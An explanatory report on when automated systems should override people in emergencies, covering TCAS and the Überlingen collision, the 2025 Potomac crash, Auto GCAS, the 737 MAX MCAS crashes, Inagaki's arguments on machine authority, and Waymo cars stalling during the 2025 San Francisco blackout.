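Officials often fear that needless warnings make people less likely to follow later ones. Abramson told Public Health Watch that people who feel a danger was exaggerated are less likely to follow instructions the next time, and Live Science lists memories of needless evacuations among the reasons people stay. Both are plausible expert views, but neither comes with a measurement of the effect. Nobody seems to have measured whether the false alert in Los Angeles changed what people did afterwards. KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency* pointed out that McChrystal Group's review didn't cover the incident.

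Rita offers a rough test, because for most of the people who fled Houston it was a very unpleasant false alarm. In the poll taken soon afterwards, 62% of Houston-area residents said they would leave if another Category 4 hurricane were heading for the city, more than had left for Rita. Poll answers are weak evidence of what people will do, and some of the 62% lived in places where they ought to stay. Still, more than 1.5 million people did leave for Ike three years later.

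Hart says she would evacuate again if her life depended on it. Chris Jones, who left in 2005 with a grandfather struggling to breathe from an oxygen tank, is less sure. He told Public Health Watch that "sometimes it's like the evacuation is just as bad as the storm". The journey put him off, and it can be just as miserable when the warning is correct. If he is typical, officials who want people to obey the next order should worry at least as much about traffic as about the accuracy of the forecast.

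## Mid-air collision warnings that outrank the controller

When two airliners are about to collide, their pilots may have less than a minute to act, which leaves little time to refer the decision to anyone else. Since November 2003, international rules have required pilots to follow the instructions of a computer in the cockpit, even if an air traffic controller tells them to do the opposite.

This rule seems to put machines above humans, but it also puts local decisions above central ones, because each aircraft has its own computer, which deals only with nearby traffic. The aircraft can still benefit from coordination, because their computers coordinate which one will climb and which will descend.

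### How two computers agree

The system is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an accident study by the American aviation regulator, explains how it works. Each computer sends out radio signals, and the transponders of other aircraft reply. From the replies it works out how far away each aircraft is, how high it is and roughly in which direction. It then estimates the time left until the two aircraft are closest, known as tau. For aircraft flying straight at each other, this is simply

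tau = distance ÷ closing speed

Two aircraft 8 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots will meet in 48 seconds. Above 20,000 feet, the computer issues a traffic advisory at that point, with a voice calling "Traffic, traffic" and a yellow symbol on the display. The pilots should look for the other aircraft and get ready to manoeuvre, but not do so yet. The display is too imprecise to steer by, and the other crew would not know about the manoeuvre.

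Thirty-five seconds before their closest approach, when the aircraft are just under 6 miles apart, the computer issues a resolution advisory if it predicts they will pass too close in height. The command is always vertical because TCAS doesn't measure direction accurately enough for turn commands.

If both aircraft carry the full system, the first computer to detect the threat compares a climb with a descent, normally picks whichever gives more separation, and signals the other computer to choose the opposite direction. If both pick the same direction at the same moment, the computer on the aircraft with the higher identification number switches. Neither the pilots nor the controller takes part in this.

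The designers assumed that pilots would respond within five seconds and climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute, without asking the controller. If that isn't enough, the computer can command 2,500 feet a minute or reverse the direction. Pilots have only two and a half seconds to respond to these later commands, according to a manual quoted in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), an investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board.

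### How one pilot's override defeats the other's response

A climb of 1,500 feet a minute is 25 feet a second. Suppose two aircraft are at the same height, 35 seconds from collision, and the pilots take five seconds to respond. If we ignore the time needed to build up speed, an aircraft whose pilots follow a warning to climb at that rate climbs 750 feet in the remaining 30 seconds.

| What the crews do | Vertical gap when they meet |
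|---|---|
| Both obey, so one climbs and the other descends | 1,500 feet |
| One obeys and the other stays level | 750 feet |
| One obeys and the other does the opposite of its advisory | None |

Doing the opposite of the computer's advice is therefore much worse than doing nothing. When the advice to a pilot is to climb, the other crew has been told to descend, which is safe only on the assumption that she will climb. If she descends instead, perhaps for a sensible reason such as an order from the controller, the aircraft could both be descending. Her descent would have worked if the other aircraft had stayed level.

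### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board. A DHL Boeing 757 with a crew of two was carrying cargo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, on courses that crossed at right angles near Lake Constance. They collided over the German town of Überlingen, and all 71 people died.

A control centre in Zurich was responsible for the airspace. One controller was working while his colleague rested, a practice the company had tolerated for years. He repeatedly had to leave the screen he was using for the Tupolev and the 757 to handle a late arrival at a nearby airport on another screen ten feet away. Maintenance work had shut down the main telephone line and the visual alert that should have warned him of a conflict. A controller in Karlsruhe saw a warning on his screen and tried three times to ring Zurich.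 He could have called the aircraft on the emergency frequency, but regulations required him to coordinate with the responsible controller first.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order to the Tupolev |
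| 22 | TCAS tells the 757 to descend faster |
| 19 | The controller tells the Tupolev that the traffic is to its right, at 36,000 feet |
| 13 | The 757 reports a TCAS descent, while the controller is busy at the other screen |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The 757's captain disconnected the autopilot and descended as commanded. On the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb. The commander answered, "He is guiding us down." The copilot mentioned the climb command again five seconds before the collision.

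Either instruction alone would probably have prevented the collision. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time it hit the 757, so it would have passed well below a 757 that stayed level. The controller's order came seven seconds before the contrary advisory, and by then the Tupolev's crew had already decided to descend.

The controller's information was also worse than the computer's. When he described the traffic, he placed the 757 on the wrong side of the Tupolev and at an altitude it had already left. He had no display that showed the advisories, and the 757's crew did not report theirs until 23 seconds after they received it.

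TCAS also performed poorly in the last half-minute. It kept instructing a descending aircraft to climb faster, and never reversed its commands so that the 757 would climb instead. A later version of the software is better at detecting when one crew is not complying.

### What the manuals told the crews

The German investigators concluded that each crew had followed the procedures it was taught. The Tupolev's operations manual described carrying out the controller's instructions correctly as "the most important tool" and TCAS as an additional instrument. The 757's operator had based its manual on an FAA circular that gave priority to the resolution advisory.

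The TCAS manufacturer's own guide said that pilots should follow the system against a controller's instructions, but it also called the system a "backup" to air traffic control. A backup can mean a weaker system used when the main one is absent, or a last line of defence that takes over when the main one fails. The investigators thought that pilots could read the word in the first sense and conclude that the controller always had priority.

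The investigators supported the second reading by arguing that a resolution advisory appears only when other means of keeping aircraft apart have proved insufficient or wrong. This goes too far, because TCAS also issues advisories in routine situations. For example, a fast-climbing aircraft may trigger one even when it is about to level out a safe 1,000 feet below another. The better argument for that reading is that each crew must be able to predict what the other will do.

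Predictability alone does not settle whether crews should follow the controller or the computer. If both crews had put the controller first at Überlingen, the 757 would have stayed level and the Tupolev would have passed beneath it. But that would have worked only because the controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before impact. The onboard computers were monitoring the traffic throughout, but if the controller had spent another minute on the late arrival, the crews would have had no order from him to follow.

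### The near-collision over Japan and the rule of 2003

Conflicting instructions from a controller and TCAS had nearly caused a much larger disaster 17 months earlier. On 31 January 2001, a trainee controller in Japan saw that two Japan Airlines aircraft, carrying 677 people between them, were too close. He meant to tell a DC-10 to descend but gave the flight number of the other aircraft, a Boeing 747. The 747's crew began to descend and continued after a TCAS advisory to climb. The DC-10's crew followed their own advisory to descend, so both aircraft were descending.

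It was daylight, and the 747's captain saw the DC-10 in time to dive beneath it. The manoeuvre injured about 100 people. The Japanese investigators asked for a clear international rule, but their report appeared in July 2002, days after the collision at Überlingen.

*Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (Johnson, 2004) records that the German investigators made a similar request on 1 October 2002. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets flying standards, changed its procedures in November 2003. A pilot must now follow a resolution advisory at once, even against a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once the pilot reports the advisory, the controller stops directing the aircraft until the conflict is over.

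The rule still lets pilots decline an advisory that would endanger their own aircraft. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or the ground ahead take precedence over TCAS, because TCAS does not detect whether the wing has enough lift to climb or whether there is a hill in the way. A pilot who has to level off to avoid a stall gives up some of the planned separation, but in the calculation above the other crew's manoeuvre still leaves a gap of 750 feet.

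### How often pilots obey

Pilots seem to follow the rule much less often than TCAS's designers assumed. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic management across Europe, used radar recordings to track how aircraft moved after an advisory. FlightGlobal reports that the study covered twelve months in the busy core of European airspace and 1,184 advisories, each lasting at least eight seconds. Eight seconds after the first advisory, only 38% of responses were correct. Nearly 24% of the advisories had not been followed, and in 33% of cases the aircraft was doing the opposite of what was advised.

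These figures depend on what counts as following an advisory. For a climb or a descent, the aircraft had to reach the required vertical speed, within a margin that the analysts considered generous, and about half did not. But the check came at eight seconds, which is early. The captain of the 757 at Überlingen made the standard response, yet the aircraft took about 12 seconds to reach 1,500 feet a minute, so this check might have classed his response as too weak.

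Slow reactions can explain only part of the result. Compliance with some kinds of advisory was better when they lasted 12 seconds or more, but for climbs and descents it never exceeded 30%, however long the advisory lasted. Up to 22% of those responses were in the opposite direction. The study behind these figures, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), later added a second method that compares readings at 8 and 12 seconds, which helps to distinguish a late response from none. It also found that every day some aircraft flew with TCAS out of service or set to give traffic advisories only.

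Many of the advisories may have seemed needless to the crews. About 64% were instructions to level off, typically issued because the aircraft was climbing fast towards its assigned height with another aircraft at the next level. A pilot in that position expects to level off anyway, and she is usually right. But neither aircraft's computer has data on the height she has been assigned.

Leaving out advisories shorter than eight seconds may also have understated pilots' compliance, since a prompt response can end an advisory early. Eurocontrol said the study was "not well placed" to show whether poor compliance made flying less safe. The study found cases in which a wrong response left the aircraft much closer together, but too few for a statistically significant result. Radar also can't show why a crew responded as it did.

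The international associations of pilots and controllers called the results alarming and suggested that airlines give advisories more attention in recurrent training. They also warned pilots not to assume that an aircraft they can see is the one on the display. After Überlingen, the German investigators had recommended simulator practice.

Airbus has gone further by letting the autopilot fly the advisory. The function was certified on the A380 in 2009, and the company has since offered it on other models. When the autopilot is on, it flies the commanded vertical speed, and the pilots can still disconnect it. When it is off, the instruments show the pilot how far to raise or lower the nose. Flying the advisory automatically should prevent most late, weak and opposite responses. It also makes software errors more dangerous, because an error shared by many aircraft would move them unless their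 crews intervened.

### The collision near Washington, 2025

Obeying an automated system can't prevent a collision if the system doesn't issue a command. On the night of 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines regional jet was about to land at Reagan National Airport, across the Potomac from Washington, when it collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter. All 64 people on the jet and the three on the helicopter died.

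The tower controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters. About two minutes before the collision, he told the helicopter crew about the jet, one of five airplanes approaching from the south in the dark. The instructor pilot said he had it in sight and asked for visual separation, which means the pilot takes responsibility for keeping clear by eye. The controller agreed, in effect leaving the decision to local judgment because the pilot claimed to have the necessary information. The NTSB found that the instructor had never positively identified the jet.

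An alarm warned the controller of the conflict 26 seconds before the collision. He asked the helicopter crew again whether they could see the jet and then told them to pass behind it. One of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit button for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words "pass behind". The instructor again said he had the traffic in sight.

When the jet was at 448 feet, about 20 seconds before the impact, its TCAS announced "Traffic, traffic". It gave no instruction to manoeuvre, because TCAS issues no resolution advisories below 900 feet during a descent. PSA's pilots were forbidden to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. They were making a demanding turn towards the runway at night, and the spoken warning didn't indicate where to look. They did not notice the helicopter until about a second before it hit them.

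The height limit is a standing instruction built into every TCAS unit. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026) describes it as a trade-off to reduce nuisance alerts. When engineers set the limit, aircraft waiting on the ground could trigger resolution advisories in aircraft coming in to land. Modern transponders can signal that an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody lowered the limit in response. Like the "stay put" instruction at Grenfell, the limit remained in force after an important reason for it had weakened.

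Pilots may also misread the absence of a resolution advisory. It is mildly reassuring after a traffic advisory above the height limit, but means nothing below it, where the system doesn't issue resolution advisories. Investigators asked five PSA pilots about the limits, and only one knew the height at which resolution advisories stop. Another PSA captain said that he trusted the tower "one hundred percent" and would go on trusting it after a traffic advisory on this approach. Nobody knows whether the pilots who died were reassured when no resolution advisory came.

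The NTSB thought the pilots would probably have obeyed a resolution advisory, since their airline told them to do so even if it contradicted the controller. To find out whether an advisory could have helped, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter at least 100 times for each of several versions of the equipment. They counted near misses, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

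| Change to the equipment | Reduction in the risk of a near miss |
|---|---|
| Existing TCAS, with resolution advisories down to 300 feet | More than 65% |
| ACAS Xa, the successor to TCAS, with resolution advisories down to 300 feet | More than 90% |
| A helicopter version of the successor, with the jet's limits unchanged | More than 50% |

TCAS's successor alone would not have issued a command on the jet, because it has the same height limits, but it would have given the traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier.

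The simulated pilots followed every resolution advisory after five seconds, or after three seconds for a follow-up command. Eurocontrol's radar data suggest that real pilots are much less reliable, so the reductions are best read as what the equipment could achieve if crews always complied. They also apply only to this encounter, not to low-altitude flying in general.

Lower limits would make pilots abandon some landings unnecessarily. Resolution advisories were already occurring about 15 times a month within ten nautical miles of the airport, and pilots often regard those that arise during visual separation as a nuisance. Even a traffic advisory can disrupt a landing. When investigators had two PSA crews search for traffic for five seconds during a simulation of the same approach, one captain ended up too high and abandoned the landing. A climb command near the runway would also end the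 landing. However, ACAS Xa should issue fewer needless commands, since FAA studies suggest that it cuts total alerts by 65%.

The NTSB put the main blame on the FAA, for placing a helicopter route so close to a runway's approach path and failing to act on warnings about it. It also blamed the air traffic system's heavy reliance on pilots to keep clear by sight. It treated the limitations of the collision warning systems as a contributing factor, and asked the FAA to study whether the height limits on ACAS Xa can safely be lowered and, if so, to require the change on every aircraft that must carry TCAS.

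## Automatic systems that take control from the pilot

TCAS issues instructions that pilots on most aircraft must carry out themselves. Some other computers move the controls without the pilot's approval. Their designers decide years in advance when the computer will act, and every aircraft of the same type has the same rule. Each computer uses readings from its own aircraft, so it can have information that nobody on the ground would get in time. But because the aircraft share the rule, a mistake in it can endanger any of them.

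The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has saved about a dozen American fighter pilots, while the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX helped cause two crashes that killed everyone on board.

### A fighter jet that pulls up by itself

On a training flight, a student in an F-16 fighter blacked out during a turn at more than 8 g, or eight times the force of gravity. His jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet. He was less than four seconds from the ground, according to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an article in a US Air Force magazine. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, kept radioing "Two recover", but the student could not hear him. Auto GCAS then rolled the jet upright, put it into a 5 g climb and levelled it off, as a cockpit recording later showed.

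The system predicts the aircraft's path from its altitude and satellite-navigation position, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system prompts the pilot to pull up. If the pilot does nothing, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and returns control once the aircraft is safe.

The designers gave it three priorities, in this order:

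1. Do no harm. The system must not exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must still be able to fly low, attack ground targets and keep close formation.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

The designers ranked the system's whole purpose last, which means they would accept some preventable crashes to avoid interrupting pilots who are in control. They had a practical reason, since pilots can switch the system off and will do so if it keeps interrupting them.

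To find out when an automatic recovery would annoy a pilot, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached their own comfort threshold. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes the result as a "nuisance budget", the interval between the point where pilots would no longer object to a recovery and the last point where the hardest possible recovery would still clear the ground. The system has to act within that interval, when an alert pilot would already have acted.

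Earlier designs used height above the ground, instead of time, to trigger the computer. Suppose a jet is flying at about 490 knots and can go straight into a 5-g pull-up. It needs about 80 feet to level off from a 10-degree dive, but about 1,500 feet from a 45-degree dive. A computer set to intervene at 80 feet would act too late to pull out of the steep dive, but one set to 1,500 feet would interrupt nearly every low-level flight.

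Pilots have several ways to keep control. If they pull up hard enough themselves, the system does not step in. Two arrows on the display move together as a recovery approaches, so pilots can see it coming. They can also override the system, according to Defence Blog. Lyons and his co-workers interviewed 15 test pilots, who trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The researchers saw a danger in the arrows, because pilots could use them to fly closer to the ground than they otherwise would.

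The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither count is dated, and the higher one may be more recent. Both pilot counts exceed the ten lives that the Air Force had expected the system to save over the F-16's remaining service.

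The system's failures are harder to count than its successes. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where much of the testing took place, engineers have since adjusted the path predictions and height margins, partly to make unwanted activations less likely. The totals of pilots saved don't include crashes the system failed to prevent or recoveries nobody needed. AFRL's claim that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes is a design estimate based on past accidents, not a success rate in service.

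### How MCAS pushed the nose down

The 737 MAX's engines are bigger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing said it added MCAS so the aircraft would feel and fly like other 737s, according to The Independent. MCAS acted when a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls. MCAS lowered the angle by tilting the stabiliser, the large horizontal surface on the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

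On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX with a faulty sensor took off from Jakarta carrying 189 people. MCAS, an automatic flight-control system, pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff.

Each MCAS activation lasted up to about ten seconds and could move the stabiliser 2.5 degrees. Pilots could stop and reverse the movement with the trim switches on the control column. But MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switches, because the faulty sensor still showed a high angle. If a pilot reversed only 1.5 of the 2.5 degrees each time, the aircraft would be four degrees out of trim after four activations. The Lion Air captain corrected nearly all of the movement, but then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too brief.

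Boeing had not told airline pilots that MCAS existed. It expected them to recognise the movement as a runaway stabiliser and follow the existing procedure, which was to switch off the stabiliser's electric motor with two cut-out switches and then turn a wheel by hand. The previous crew of the same aircraft had done this and landed safely, with the help of a third pilot in the cockpit. But according to the Indonesian accident investigators' *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (KNKT, 2019), the crew's entry in the defect log was incomplete, and nobody fixed the fault.

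Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, following FAA guidance. Two crews took about eight seconds, according to the South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*. By then, most of a ten-second MCAS activation was over. Boeing had also assumed that pulling back on the column would be enough to counter MCAS, but in a simulator test after the crash, the column became too heavy to move after two uncorrected activations. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* notes that Boeing had not examined what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly by mistake.

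After the crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines to use the cut-out switches if the nose kept going down. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced the same problem shortly after taking off from Addis Ababa. They used the switches, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the wheel by hand. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

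The crews also faced other alarms. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NTSB cites competing pilot warnings and flawed safety assumptions* (2019) describes warnings that shook, clacked and lit up throughout the Ethiopian cockpit. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not given enough thought to the effect of so many alerts at once. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said neither crew had responded as Boeing and the regulator had expected. The board did not assess the pilots' actions in its recommendations.

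Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) explains that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including reliance on a single sensor. Others were poor training, incomplete reporting of the fault and weak oversight of the design. Bellamy (2019) notes that the investigators did not single out one cause in their report, although some news accounts said they chiefly blamed Boeing.

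The Ethiopian investigators published their final report in December 2022 and blamed the repeated commands from MCAS. American investigators who had taken part agreed that MCAS was a cause, but thought the crew could have recovered by following the existing procedures properly. That may be true, but it is a weak defence of the design, because only one of the three crews that faced these false activations landed safely, and that crew had a third pilot with them.

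### The same kind of authority, used differently

| | Auto GCAS | MCAS at the time of the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Satellite position, altitude and a terrain map | One angle-of-attack sensor |
| Trigger | A predicted crash, after an alert pilot would have reacted | A high angle-of-attack reading |
| Duration | One recovery, and then the pilot has control again | Up to about ten seconds, with repeats |
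| Pilots' knowledge | They know about the system and can see a recovery coming | Before the first crash, Boeing had not told them it existed |
| Override | Pulling up first, an override function or switching it off | Trim switches for a temporary stop, or cut-out switches to disable it |

False activations also have different consequences. If the terrain map is wrong, Auto GCAS may pull a jet up over flat ground. The pull-up could be dangerous in close formation, but it normally takes the jet away from the ground and ends within seconds. A false activation of MCAS after take-off pushed an airliner towards the ground, and the pilots had to keep correcting it.

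A second sensor would have helped, since the computer could have compared the two readings and done nothing if they disagreed. But the other faults would still have mattered, because two sensors can fail together. Telling pilots about the system was not enough. The Ethiopian crew had more information than the Lion Air crew, but they had to identify the right procedure amid many alarms and complete it before the aircraft was flying too fast.

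The comparison is somewhat unfair to airliners, because a fighter is built for a 5-g climb that would overstress a passenger jet. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, reports that some engineers nevertheless see no reason why similar technology couldn't go into airliners, and that pilots insist on having final authority.

### Inagaki's case for machines that act without permission

Pilots' claim to final authority reflects a common engineering principle that a human must always be able to decide what the automation does. In *Adaptive Automation* (2003), Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, accepts this principle in general but denies that it always holds. People most need help when they are overloaded, and they may then have no time to ask for it or approve it.

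His main example is an engine failure during take-off. Pilots calculate a speed called V1 before each flight. If the engine fails below V1 they should stop, and if it fails above V1 they should take off and come back to land. V1 is usually called "takeoff decision speed", which is misleading because the pilot has to decide before reaching it. Flight Safety Foundation points out that if she is going to stop, she must already be taking the first action to do so by V1.

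The pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide and start to slow down. At a V1 of 140 knots, the aircraft covers about 236 feet every second. If she hesitates for two seconds before braking, she uses up more than 470 feet of the runway she needed to stop.

Inagaki built a probability model of this choice. In the model, the alert may be false, and the pilot may misread the situation or be unsure whether to believe the alert. A burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. Wrong decisions and late ones both cause losses, which vary with the circumstances. He then calculated how the expected loss after an alert depends on who has authority.

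He found that the pilot should decide when the aircraft is well below V1. The computer should decide when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate because she can't tell whether the engine has failed. Between these speeds, who should decide depends on the situation. This makes sense because stopping from a low speed is fairly safe, so it is worth letting the pilot question a doubtful alert. Near V1 there is no time for that, and a delay can be worse than either stopping or continuing the takeoff.

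The alert "Engine failure" means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it under pressure. Inagaki suggested that the display should show "Go" or "Abort" instead. But in experiments with two colleagues, he found that decisions were more accurate when authority could pass to the computer than with better displays alone.

*Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) gives the general argument for acting rather than warning, using the example of a car whose driver fails to brake. Let d be the probability that the computer correctly detects the danger and the driver's failure to act, and r the probability that the driver responds properly to a warning. A warning then prevents the accident with probability d × r, and automatic braking with probability d. If d is 0.95 and r is 0.8, a warning prevents the accident 76% of the time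 and automatic braking 95% of the time. For an unconscious pilot, r is zero, so a warning cannot prevent the accident.

Inagaki and Sheridan acknowledge that the computer may also brake when there is no danger, and that another car may then hit the driver from behind. This is worse than a needless warning, but their formulas don't quantify the difference. Suppose, for example, that on one flight in a million an unconscious pilot is about to hit the ground, and that on ten flights in a million the computer acts by mistake. With d at 0.95, automatic action prevents 0.95 crashes per million flights. If one mistaken action in a hundred causes a crash, the system also causes 0.1 crashes per million flights and is clearly worth having. If half of them cause a crash, it causes five, and the aircraft would be safer without it.

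### Does the argument justify MCAS?

MCAS does not meet Inagaki's main condition, that the human cannot respond in time. Boeing gave it authority so that the aircraft would handle like its predecessors, and the pilots on these flights were conscious and trying to climb. Its safety case relied on pilots reacting within three seconds to correct a failure, whereas Auto GCAS was meant for pilots who reacted too slowly.

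MCAS also lacked two safeguards that Inagaki (2005) proposes in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*. He argues that a machine may take a life-saving action without an order if the operator has approved such actions beforehand. An F-16 pilot who leaves Auto GCAS on has arguably done so, but pilots who had never heard of MCAS could not have approved its actions. He also suggests that the machine should announce what it is about to do and then do it at once, so that the action does not surprise the operator, but MCAS made no announcement.

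Another of Inagaki's examples supports giving machines some authority even over an alert pilot. In 1995 a Boeing 757 was descending towards a mountain near Cali, Colombia, when its ground warning sounded. The pilot promptly pulled up and applied full thrust, but forgot that the speed brakes on the wings were still extended, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki argues that the computer should have retracted the brakes, because it is almost impossible to imagine a pilot wanting speed brakes and full thrust together. Unlike MCAS, which worked against what the pilots were trying to do, such a rule would have helped the pilot climb.

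Inagaki also described this kind of conflict long before the 737 MAX crashes. At Nagoya in 1994, an Airbus pilot accidentally commanded the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb. He then tried to continue the landing without properly cancelling the command. The autopilot treated his attempts to descend as a disturbance and moved the stabiliser to counter them. He pushed harder, and the aircraft stalled and crashed. The Lion Air captain had the opposite problem, because the nose kept going down while he tried to raise it.

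Inagaki and Sheridan suggest letting people take back control after a machine has taken it. Their example is a steering wheel that stiffens when a lane change seems unsafe, but still turns if the driver applies more force. On the 737 MAX, the trim switches overrode MCAS, but only until five seconds after the pilots let go. The cut-out switches could keep MCAS off, but they also disabled the electric motor the pilots needed to undo what it had done.

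Boeing later changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree too much. It now acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it cannot push the nose down further than a pilot can counter by pulling back on the column. The first change makes false activations rarer, and the other two make them much easier to survive.

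## Driverless taxis in the San Francisco blackout, and California's emergency orders

Auto GCAS pulls a jet up without waiting for approval, because a pilot who has blacked out cannot give it. A driverless taxi at a junction usually has more time. If its software has low confidence in what to do next, the car can stop and send a request to a person at the company. This step, called escalation, is a sensible precaution as long as only a few cars need help at once.

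On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had hundreds of cars in the area. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes videos of the cars stuck at junctions with their hazard lights on. Many were waiting for answers from remote staff, who had more questions than they could handle.

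### From a dark signal to a queue

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and they take turns crossing. But a car may first send a request to a remote assistant and wait for an answer. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a statement Waymo published three days after the blackout, calls this a confirmation check. The assistant gives guidance, but the car's software keeps control of the driving.

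This is a good rule for a single car, because human drivers at a dead signal may not take turns properly or stop at all, and a delay of a few seconds is minor compared with a crash. Waymo adopted the check early in its deployment and says it worked in smaller power cuts.

Driverless cars can be left waiting for help when requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose a company has 800 cars, and each asks for help once every 20 minutes. That makes 40 requests a minute, and the staff can answer 60. If a power failure means each car needs help after every 2 minutes 40 seconds of driving, 300 requests arrive each minute and the backlog grows by 240 a minute.

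The backlog doesn't grow at that rate for long, because a waiting car makes no new requests. It levels off with about 640 cars stopped and 160 driving. Each car waits nearly 11 minutes for an answer, drives for less than three, and stops again. Every car follows a cautious rule correctly, and a test with one car would never reveal the problem, because a single car gets its answer at once.

Hiring 20% more staff would hardly help, since about 608 cars would still be waiting. To prevent the backlog altogether, the company would need five times as many staff, most of whom would be idle on an ordinary day. It would be much cheaper to make the cars request help less often. If they did so at only one in six of the signals that now prompt a request, the original staff would receive 50 requests a minute and could handle them.

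### What happened on the day

The two main accounts are filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees driverless taxi services. Waymo (2026) answered the commission's questions in January. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, filed its *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) in February on behalf of itself and the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

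| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car in the way |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff ask Waymo to move a car that has stopped an ambulance |
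| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, and the city tells driverless car companies to avoid the area |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ring Waymo about a car blocking Grant Avenue |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the commission's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, mistakenly counted stops as cars when it reported "over 1500" stalled robotaxis in its summary of a city hearing in March. Waymo says that some of the stops had nothing to do with dark signals, and that it can't always tell afterwards whether a car needed help. The number of cars that stalled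 because of the blackout is therefore unknown, but it cannot be more than 829.

More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the others, at least 63 according to SFCTA, people had to retrieve the car. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. That duration is the most important figure, because two minutes at a junction and forty minutes in front of an ambulance would each count as one stop.

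Waymo also reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. This is good evidence that a car can usually handle a dark signal, but much weaker evidence about the fleet as a whole, because the total includes the first five hours, when Waymo says there was little trouble.

### Blocked fire crews and an unanswered hotline

A Waymo lawyer told the commission in January that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The fire department's dispatch records contain three such instances.

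At the substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo car themselves so that more engines could get in. An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. came across a disabled car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. The first engine reached the Grant Avenue fire in four minutes, but a Waymo car blocked another unit on its way there. Waymo's account of a backlog that began at about 5 p.m. fits the ambulance and Grant Avenue cases but not the substation case, which happened more than two and a half hours earlier.

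The city admits that its records are incomplete and that it is hard to separate the effect of the cars from that of the blackout. Emergency operators took about 40% more calls than on an average day, and most were unrelated to driverless cars. Still, the city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo car blocked public transport.

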